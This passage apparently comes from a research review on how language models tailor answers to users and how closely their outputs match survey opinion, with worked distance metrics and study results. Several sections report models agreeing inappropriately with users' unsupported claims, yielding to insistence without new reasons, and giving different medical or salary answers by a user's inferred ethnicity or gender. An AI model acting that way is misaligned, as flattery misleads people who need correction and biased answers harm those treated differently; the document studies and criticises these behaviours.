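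A high figure isn't always a fault. If all you know about someone is their group, the group's typical answer is a sensible guess, and a model that always gave it would score almost 100% on this measure. Profiles brought most models' answers closer to people's real ones. But they moved Qwen2.5-7B's answers toward the group's for 69% of people, and its answers matched people's real ones less well than without profiles. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated conversation, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32%, but its answers matched people's real ones less well than when it had no information about them.

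In Wang and colleagues' tests, models made the opposite error and portrayed groups as more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues' models also saw eight real answers from each person, so the demographic label may have added less information. Telling a model to pay less attention to identity might correct exaggerated differences, but it wouldn't restore real differences that the model has understated.

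### Different answers to people who need the same one

A model's guess about who is asking can also affect its answers to questions where the asker's identity should make no difference. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added such a question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. A doctor checked the medical ones.

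Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers to people of different ethnicities and genders. In some subject areas, the answers differed on more than half the questions. The models were more likely to advise Black users than white users with the same symptoms to seek medical attention. They also recommended lower salaries to non-white applicants than to white applicants with the same qualifications.

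The share of questions affected probably overstates the problem. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues kept the questions each model was least certain about, and with thousands of conversations even a small shift can be statistically significant. The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, so the models may have reacted partly to what people had discussed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, studied how models answer users who state their identity outright. Llama 3.3's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions varied by up to 3.8% across 18 identities. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier worked about equally well for every identity, which suggests that the model knew the facts but expressed them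 differently.

Their remedy is to check whether a trait changes the right answer. Software finds each statement of identity in a request, and a model judges whether deleting it would change the information needed to answer. If not, the model removes it and answers the neutral version. It can then adapt the tone to the user, as long as the meaning stays the same. Removing irrelevant traits reduced the differences between identities by 77% on average. Instructing models to ignore identity instead was less reliable, and on harmful requests it increased the differences by 32%.

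If a patient asks about painkillers, this check should keep "I have liver disease" and remove "I am a Christian". But it detects only explicit statements, so it would miss the cues in how people write that concerned Kearney and colleagues.

### Agreeing with the user

Models' answers vary more with a user's stated politics than with demographic traits. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography of the user followed by a political survey question. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

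Loaded wording can have a similar effect even if the user never mentions politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Seven open models switched sides between the two versions in 16.9% of pairs, and three closed models in 4.2%.

Agreeing with a user is often correct, but it is sycophantic when the user needs a correction or a qualification. To separate the two cases, the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) labeled how well supported each of 3,298 user claims was before testing any model. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the claim raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.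 A profile of someone else made little difference.

Even without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of claims from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% of claims from users who seemed closed to it, the people who most needed a correction.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found similar effects with real histories. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then had models give advice on personal conflicts and checked whether the replies found any fault with the person asking. Adding a stored profile of the user increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't always have this effect. Stored memories can also lead a model to confirm a "memory" it never had, an error that *OP-Bench* (2026)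 tests for.

Sycophancy can even look like pluralism. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) observe in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model that mirrors every user reproduces the overall distribution of their views. If every resident of Wu and Bodhwani's city told such a model their view on car-free streets, its answers would match the city's split of views exactly, but each resident would hear only the opinion they already held.

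Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models respond when a user makes a contested claim and then insists on it without giving any new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. The prompts were designed to pressure the models, so these rates don't measure how often models give way in ordinary use.

### Traits that nobody disclosed

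People can't easily stop a model from inferring things about them, even if they decline to answer a question. *Beyond PII* (2025) reviews research in which models inferred location, age, income and sex from ordinary text. Tools that remove names and cities from a message offer little protection, because a model may still recognize a city from a landmark. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 80.4% of the demographic traits and 74.6% of the mental-health traits that came up in conversations. The demographic figure is higher partly because people tended to state traits like age and marital status outright.

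Details that reveal little separately can identify someone when combined. In Wang and colleagues' survey data, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight answers singled out 18%, and the two together singled out 90%. Wang and colleagues apply the principle of data minimization, which limits the use of personal data to what a purpose requires. They recommend that survey organizations test which estimates improve when a model sees the demographic record. Chatbot developers could apply the same standard to inferences. For example, answering a question about a minimum age requires the asker's location but not their religion.

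When a model infers context, it can state what it has assumed so the user can correct it, which works well for "Assuming you live in Nebraska". For sensitive traits, a conditional answer is better because it requires no guess about the user. "Since you seem to be depressed" could hurt or expose someone even if it is true, and a person who corrects a wrong guess may have to reveal more about themselves. Stating an assumption also doesn't address what a service infers and stores without mentioning it.

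### Learning a person's judgments from examples

Users can also show a model what they think by giving examples, such as five films they liked and three they didn't. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to learn from such examples in-context steerability. A model with this ability starts with a range of preferences the person might have and updates it with each example, much as it updates its estimate of where someone lives. This differs from using examples to show a model which task to do, such as translation, when it already knows how to do it.

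Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of three open models. Many of the tasks were to predict a person's answers or ratings from others that person had given. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On standard tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The loss therefore seems specific to tasks where the examples must override the model's expectations.

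Post-training often made the models' confidence less reliable, even when their best guesses were nearly as accurate as before. On World Values Survey questions, Google's Gemma 3 picked the person's actual answer 42.1% of the time before post-training and 40.4% after. But its average cross-entropy loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, meaning the typical probability it gave that answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. This gap grew only from 1.2 to 2.4 points for the Llama model, so the damage varies a lot between models. The researchers' own training method avoided this damage.

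An overconfident model will ask too few questions. If it is 87% sure where someone lives but is right only 65% of the time at that confidence, it will calculate the value of asking as 0.13 when the actual value is 0.35. Sorensen and colleagues similarly argue that agents can safely act alone when they have good reason to be confident of a user's preference and should ask when they don't.

### Inferring, asking or stating an assumption

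In the minimum-age example, a model that infers the place says "18" to people who write in the first place's usual language and "21" to everyone else. With only two places, the model could state both rules, but the example stands in for cases with too many rules to list.

| Policy | Right at once | Right in the end | Effort for users | Who ends up without a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "18" | 60% | 60% | None | Everyone in the second place |
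| Infer silently | 86% | 86% | None | 10% of askers in the first place, 20% in the second |
| Infer and state the assumption | 86% | 86 to 100% | Everyone reads a few more words, and up to 14% correct the model | People who don't notice the mistake |
| Ask | 0% | 100% if everyone replies | Everyone answers a question | People who leave without replying |

When the model infers where people live without asking, its errors fall on those who are unusual for their location. Someone who has moved to the second place but still writes in the language of the first may get the wrong age every time they ask, while most of their neighbors never do. Asking people where they live avoids this, but everyone then has to answer an extra question, including the 86% whom the model would have answered correctly without it.

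If answering a question or correcting the model again costs a user 0.1, asking is worth 0.90. Suppose that reading a stated assumption costs 0.01, and that a share $m$ of the people who get the wrong age notice and correct it. Stating the assumption is then worth

$$0.86 - 0.01 + 0.14 \times 0.9\,m$$

which is more than 0.90 if at least 40% of them notice. Without the language signal, 86% would have to notice. Researchers have studied clarifying questions much more than stated assumptions, so it is unclear how many people would. If every wrong answer that goes unnoticed costs 10 points, about 95% would have to notice even with the signal, and the model should ask.

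## How closely model outputs match survey opinion

A model can sample or report a population's views in the right proportions only if it has learned those proportions. Researchers test this by giving a model multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and measuring distributional alignment, which is how closely the model's distribution over the answers matches that of the people polled. The result depends heavily on how they obtain the model's distribution. The same model can look worse than a blind guess by one method and fairly accurate by another.

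### Measuring the distance

The human distribution comes from adding up respondents' answers. Polls reach some kinds of people more easily than others, so pollsters give each respondent $h$ a weight $w_h$, with the weights adding up to 1, and count people from under-represented groups more heavily. The human share of answer $y$ is the total weight of those who chose it:

$$P(y) = \sum_{h \text{ chose } y} w_h$$

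Suppose a poll asks how much car-free streets have improved a city. The weighted shares are 40% for "a great deal", 30% for "a fair amount", 20% for "not too much" and 10% for "not at all". A model's shares for the same answers, in the same order, are 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

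The total variation distance here is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) = 0.2$, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change for the distributions to match.

Wasserstein distance also counts how far those answers have to move. When the options have an order, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares $F(k)$, the shares of people who chose one of the first $k$ options:

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

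The cumulative shares are 40, 70 and 90% for people and 20, 70 and 90% for the model, so the distance is 0.2, because a fifth of the model's answers would have to move one step to match people's. If the model had answered 20, 30, 20 and 30%, its cumulative shares would be 20, 50 and 70%, and the distance would be $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6$, because a fifth of its answers would have to move three steps. The alignment score is 1 minus the distance divided by $N-1$, the largest possible distance for $N$ options, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The first set of model answers scores 0.93 and the second scores 0.80.

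Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, both run from 0 to 1, and they stay finite even if the model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose. The table adds a model that gives every option an equal share and one that always gives the same answer:

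| Model's answers (people: 40/30/20/10) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Alignment score from Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/50/20/10 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 20/30/20/30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) uses Wasserstein distance because most survey options have an order. If every respondent says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is much closer than one that says "not at all", but total variation distance scores them the same. For options without an order, such as political parties, total variation or Jensen–Shannon distance makes more sense.

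A model that ignores the question and gives every answer an equal share gets an alignment score of 0.83, so a score of 0.8 is not good here. The distance between the model's answers and people's answers can also be small when the model leaves out an opinion entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70, 20 and 10% across three answers, and a model splits 70, 30 and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

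### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

The oldest method uses the model's log-probabilities. Researchers show the model a question with lettered options, look up the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a model answering as a Democrat about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log-probabilities of the four options are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. After exponentiating and rescaling, "a great deal" gets 55%, "a fair amount" gets 45%, and the other two options get almost nothing.

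Reading a model's answer distribution from its token probabilities takes a single run, but some interfaces limit access to those probabilities. OpenAI's, for example, returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods for simulating survey answers.

Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works with any model, including one that writes out its reasoning before answering, but the counts are noisy. To make fewer requests, researchers can ask for a sequence of 30 answers in one reply.

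In the third method, the model writes the percentage of a group that would choose each option. This verbalized distribution can differ from the results of the other methods. A model might correctly write that 30% of a city's residents want exemptions for some vehicles and still recommend broad expansion every time someone asks for its own choice.

### Early results from log-probabilities

Santurkar and colleagues built the first large test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of American adults. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it. Each group's answers were closer to the whole public's than any model's were. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change.

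Post-training on human feedback generally made models match survey opinion less closely. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, and it gave President Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. OpenAI's post-training also changed which groups the models resembled. Base models were closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. Santurkar and colleagues note that this change fits what OpenAI had reported about the workers who rated its models' replies.

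text-davinci-003 tended to choose whatever most liberals and moderates chose, and so didn't reproduce the disagreement among real Democrats. A test that compared only the most common answers would have missed this difference and scored the model as a good match for Democrats. Telling the models which group to imitate moved most models' answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the same groups were still matched worst.

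Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one of Anthropic's post-trained models and measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

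The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than people's were. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the polls, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers toward those of people in that country, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of both Americans and Russians told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. With the Russia prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak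 those languages.

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the same questions. The table gives Jensen–Shannon distances from the answers of people in three countries, averaged over five prompts, before and after post-training:

| Model | Japan | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
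| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 |

In Sorensen and colleagues' study, the distance grew in every case except one. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. They advise caution about that result because they couldn't confirm that the two OpenAI models were versions of the same model.

The base models weren't good matches either. Each model's answers were further from both Japanese and American answers than those two are from each other, a distance of 0.26.

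Post-training predictably concentrates a model's answers because it rewards the single best reply. But we can't tell from log-probabilities whether the model has lost its knowledge of public opinion or has only stopped answering in proportion to it.

### Models that describe what they cannot sample

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to test whether models fail to match a distribution because they lack information about it or because they can't reproduce it. They told models the probability of heads and had them simulate a toss. The models' log-probabilities were far from the stated probability, but the models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 tosses.

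Meister and colleagues then ran the comparison on real opinions. They used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. They told each model which group to represent, and in half the tests they also showed it the group's answers to up to five other questions. These are the average total variation distances for GPT-4, along with two simple baselines:

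| Method | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, verbalized percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, log-probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 |
| GPT-4, sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, log-probabilities | 0.550 |
| Everything on the group's actual most common answer | 0.712 |

The unadjusted log-probabilities of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 all matched survey opinion less closely than an equal share for every answer would. The percentages GPT-4 wrote out were clearly better than a guess, so a developer who judged it by its log-probabilities alone would wrongly conclude that it had almost no information about public opinion.

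Meister and colleagues call the shortfall in sampling the knowledge-to-simulation gap, defined as the percentage by which the error of the 30-answer sequence exceeds the error of the written percentages. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus, whose written percentages were the most accurate. Some of the gap is unavoidable because 30 answers can't represent a distribution exactly, so even a perfect sampler would have had an error of 0.115.

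Ahnert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study. They had ten open models simulate individual respondents to two American and two German political surveys, using eight methods of producing an answer, and generated 32 million answers in total. They then added up the simulated answers within groups, such as women or residents of one state, and compared the totals with those from the real surveys.

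The percentages the model wrote out matched the groups well in all four surveys. Their total variation distance was lower than that of the first-token probabilities by 0.22 for votes in Germany's 2017 election and by 0.30 for votes in 2025. For votes in the 2016 US election, the improvement was only 0.03 and may have been due to chance. Having the model reason first did not consistently improve the match and sometimes made it worse.

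A different method, making the model choose one option in a fixed format, best predicted how each individual would answer. This fits the distinction between estimating a distribution and predicting a single outcome. Some people's answers also can't be predicted from their profiles. For example, one respondent described as an extremely conservative Texan and a strong Republican reported voting for Hillary Clinton.

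### When a model's percentages and its answers disagree

The gap between description and behavior persists in more recent work. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions:

| Model | Alignment score, log-probabilities | Alignment score, written percentages | Questions with the same top answer |
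|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 60.5% |

On average, the answer a model estimated to be most common among people differed from the answer it was most likely to give itself on 37% of questions. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How important is family in your life?" A model writes that 40% of people would say "very important" and 35% "rather important", but when it answers the question itself, it gives "rather important" a probability of 65%. A researcher who used the percentages to predict the model's own answers would often be wrong.

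The written percentages scored higher than the log-probabilities because their spread was closer to that of human answers. The two methods were about equally accurate at identifying the most common human answer. Liu and colleagues measured spread with an entropy score that runs from 0, when one answer has the entire share, to 1, when all answers have equal shares. Human answers averaged 0.77. When the prompt named no country, the written percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the log-probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

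Liu and colleagues argue that a model can score well on the percentages it writes and still behave differently, because greedy decoding outputs the option with the highest log-probability. They propose mixing the distribution the model writes with the one given by its log-probabilities. Across six models, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the total variation distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338.

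The objection matters to anyone who will use the model's single answers, but much less if the model is used to report the spread of opinion, since the percentages are then the output. The model would not produce the mixture in either case, so a developer is better off testing the kind of output they intend to use.

Even an accurate-looking set of percentages may reflect little knowledge. When the prompt named no country, OLMo's percentages matched Mongolia better than any other country except the United States, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to the survey happened to be spread almost evenly over the options, so any fairly even set of percentages fits them well. Comparing the scores with those for equal shares makes this clear:

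| Country | Score for equal shares | Score for OLMo's percentages | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.017 |

OLMo improved on a baseline that gives every answer an equal share by almost four times as much for the United States as for Mongolia. In these three countries, a model could score about as well as the log-probability scores of 0.765 to 0.804 by ignoring the questions and using that baseline.

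The models in these studies are behind the best models of late 2026, and some concentrate their probability on fewer answers than others do. On OpinionQA questions, the log-probabilities of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, had a total variation distance of about 0.34 from human answers, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. How a company trains its model therefore seems to matter a good deal.

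### Asian publics and models' home countries

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models with Pew surveys of religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories, using log-probabilities and the alignment score based on Wasserstein distance. GPT-4o Mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%.

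The paper concludes that models represent religious views less well, but this depends on which distance measure is used. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, GPT-4o Mini matched people about equally well on religious and other questions, and Gemini matched them slightly better on the religious ones. GPT-4o Mini also scored lower on questions about demographics (88.8%) than on questions about religion.

Asking in the local language helped the open models. With questions in Sinhala instead of English, Gemma 3's divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, although the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. The drop in divergence is more encouraging than what Durmus and colleagues found in 2023, possibly because human translators had prepared the questions or because the models were newer.

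Figures for Taiwan show why readers should check which questions a score covers. Shankar and colleagues report an alignment score of 0.95 for a very small Llama 3.2 model, but a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.88 in English and 0.81 in Chinese. These can't describe the same questions if the questions have the usual four or five options. Total variation is at least as large as the divergence, so at least 81% of the answers would have to move by one step or more to match the survey, and a five-option question could then score at most $1 - 0.81/4 = 0.80$. The high score probably comes from the non-religious questions and the divergence from the religious ones.

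Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model matches the country it comes from, using an American, a Polish and a Chinese model. Each answered as 63 types of people from the United States, Slovakia and China, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Slovakia stood in for Poland because the Survey had no recent Polish data. Each model was asked 100 times for each type how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

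No model did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had the largest error of all on Chinese respondents. Its normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.436 is equivalent to moving every answer by almost four points on the scale. The Polish model, Bielik, tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. Among the American men in the example, 37% answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 in 90% of its attempts.

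The study used a single question and one model per country, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a model's national origin in general. The Chinese model was also less than half the size of the other two, which may explain its poor result. The study does show that a model from a particular country does not necessarily reflect opinion there.

### How a perfect average can hide reversed groups

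A model's answers can match the national average exactly and still be wrong for every group. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A, and the model swaps the two groups' opinions. The total variation distance is then 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group.

More generally, if group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population, with human distribution $P_g$ and model distribution $Q_g$,

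$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\sum_g w_g P_g,\ \sum_g w_g Q_g\Big) \;\le\; \sum_g w_g\, \mathrm{TV}(P_g, Q_g)$$

Errors in opposite directions for different groups cancel in the score for a whole population but not in the average score across groups. The population score can therefore make a model look better than the group average does, but never worse.

Measuring the groups separately and then averaging avoids the cancellation, but the average can still hide a large error on a small group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also reporting the result for the worst group. A model can even score well on every group while erasing the differences between them. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say "yes", a model that answers 50% for both is off by only 10 percentage points in each, but it shows no difference between the countries.

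### Sampling error, option order and wording

Finer groups contain fewer respondents, so chance alone can put a noticeable distance between a model's answers and the survey's. Suppose a group is evenly split between two answers and a model gives exactly 50% to each. If a poll reaches ten members of the group, the total variation distance between their answers and the model's will average 0.12. With 100 respondents the average falls to 0.04, and with 1,000 to 0.01. A perfect model would therefore seem to do worse on small groups than on large ones.

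Czolgowski and Iyasele measured the uncertainty in their distances by repeatedly resampling the human answers. The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten respondents and less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300. A difference of 0.1 between two models in the smallest groups could therefore easily be noise.

The order of the options can also change the result, because some models favor a position or a letter such as "A". Ahnert and colleagues asked each question with the options in the original and reversed order, and with and without letters, then measured how well each model's answers agreed across these versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the larger models scored 0.27 when the researchers read the probability of the first token, 0.60 when the models wrote percentages, and 0.74 when the models had to choose one option in a fixed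 format.

A common precaution is to average a model's answers over different orders of the options, but this can produce a false match with survey opinion. If people are evenly split between two options and a model always picks the first one listed, averaging over both orders gives 50% for each option. The result matches the survey perfectly even though the model's choices didn't depend on the question. Researchers should also report how often the model gives the same answer when the order changes. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their main results held when they reordered the options and reworded the prompts.

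People's answers depend on wording and order too. People may also tell pollsters what sounds respectable, and Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's panel has had this problem. A model that matches such a poll perfectly reproduces what people tell pollsters, which is a reasonable goal for designing a survey but less so for learning what people think.

A model's training data may include the published results of the survey it is tested on, so a close match to a well-known poll doesn't show that the model can estimate opinion on a question nobody has asked before. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election partly because the models might have been trained on the older surveys.

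### What a good score means for conversations

People seldom ask chatbots to choose between four lettered options. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether results from multiple-choice tests carry over to ordinary writing, and there are signs that they often don't. The post-trained models in their study chose the "refused" option as little as 1 or 2% of the time, even though developers had encouraged such models not to take sides on contentious issues. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and then explained that it had no personal beliefs, which a score based on the letters does not count.

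A good log-probability score is evidence that a model can stand in for survey respondents when it answers with single letters sampled at a temperature of 1, but it does not show whether the model gives users a balanced account. Suppose a chatbot gives every resident who asks about car-free streets the same accurate summary of all the views. If it had to choose a lettered survey answer, it might pick the same one each time and score poorly, although nobody who used it would be misinformed. Another model might have perfect log-probabilities and still give each resident a one-sided case.

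Scores for written percentages are more relevant to a chatbot that reports the spread of opinion, and they suggest that it shouldn't rely on memory. Across Liu and colleagues' six models, the total variation distance averaged 0.288, which means that about 29 of every 100 answers would have to move to a different option to match the survey. An error of that size could turn a city's true split of 50, 30 and 20% into 21, 59 and 20%, and the chatbot would then tell residents that most of their neighbors want exemptions when only 30% do. A chatbot that can look up a real survey should use its figures, and one that can't should describe the views without precise percentages.

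Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching how often people give an answer is different from matching their reasons for it. A model could correctly estimate that 20% of residents want to keep current access but wrongly attribute this to a dislike of cyclists, when most of them are worried about getting to the hospital. To check for such errors, researchers would have to show the model's account of each view to the people who hold it.

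## Training a model to match a population, and what else changes

Post-trained models match survey opinion poorly partly because nobody trained them to match it. Researchers have tried to improve the match by adjusting how a model samples, by training it on survey results, and by averaging the answers of many simulated people. Most of these methods help, but it is less clear whether a model that has learned to vary its answers on matters of opinion, such as car-free streets, will still give a single answer to factual questions, such as the shape of the Earth.

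### What temperature can and can't fix

The cheapest method is to raise the temperature, which spreads out probabilities that are too concentrated. It can't change their order, because under the softmax formula

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{T}\right)$$

and this ratio is above 1 whenever answer $i$ has the higher score, whatever the temperature. Suppose residents split 50, 30 and 20% between broad expansion, exemptions and no change, but a model gives these answers 30, 60 and 10%. The total variation distance is 0.30. The best possible temperature, about 4, lowers it to 0.16, hardly better than the 0.17 that equal shares would get.

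In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested temperature adjustment on OpinionQA with a very small Llama 3.2 model. Choosing one temperature for all questions cut the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question cut it to 0.11, but this requires the survey results that the model is supposed to predict.

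### Training on survey shares

Training can change the order as well as the spread. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, showed models a question with lettered options and a description of a group. They then adjusted the models to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_y P_H(y \mid q,g)\,\ln\frac{P_H(y \mid q,g)}{P_M(y \mid q,g)}\right]$$

where $q$ is the question, $g$ the group, and $P_H$ and $P_M$ the human and model shares. This differs from cross-entropy loss only by a constant, so it is smallest when the two distributions are equal.

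The training data covered 3,229 questions from Pew polls and 22 groups of Americans. Suh and colleagues tested four base models on Pew topics left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. These are the Wasserstein distances for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, with two points of comparison:

| Source of the answers | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
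|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The training carried over well to a new survey, although the remaining distance was about three times what chance differences between samples would produce. It also carried over to age groups, which were not in the training data. For these groups, training closed on average 45% of the gap between a small Llama 2 model's answers and the bottom row of the table, compared with 47% for the groups in the data.

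A model could score better on every group just by moving toward the average American. To rule this out, Suh and colleagues named one level of education in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of people at another level. After training, the answers differed more when the two levels were further apart, as they do between real groups. The model did not show this pattern before training.

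More data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would take their Mistral model from 0.096 to 0.07.

### Learning how groups differ

Anyone with enough survey data to train a model could publish the data instead. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore asked whether a trained model can get closer to the true distribution of answers than the survey sample it learned from. They started from the idea that models are poor at estimating how many people like sports cars, for example, but better at predicting that young people like them more than middle-aged people do.

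Their training has two stages. The first fits the model to the answer shares in each group, much as Suh and colleagues did. The second compares pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as rural and urban women of the same age and education. For each kind of difference, it pools all the matching pairs and works out how far the answers shift between the two groups. It then applies that shift to the larger group's predicted answers and adjusts the model's predictions for the smaller group toward the result. If only 12 older rural women answered a question, the model can thus learn about the effect of living in the country from hundreds of other people's answers.

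Huang and colleagues tested this on five surveys from Europe, China and around the world. The small samples they trained on had an average distance of 0.135 from the full surveys. After the first stage alone, the distance was 0.119 for Qwen3-32B and 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, so Llama was slightly worse than the samples. With both stages, the distance fell to 0.103 for Qwen and 0.113 for Llama. The method needed 53 to 69% less survey data for the same accuracy.

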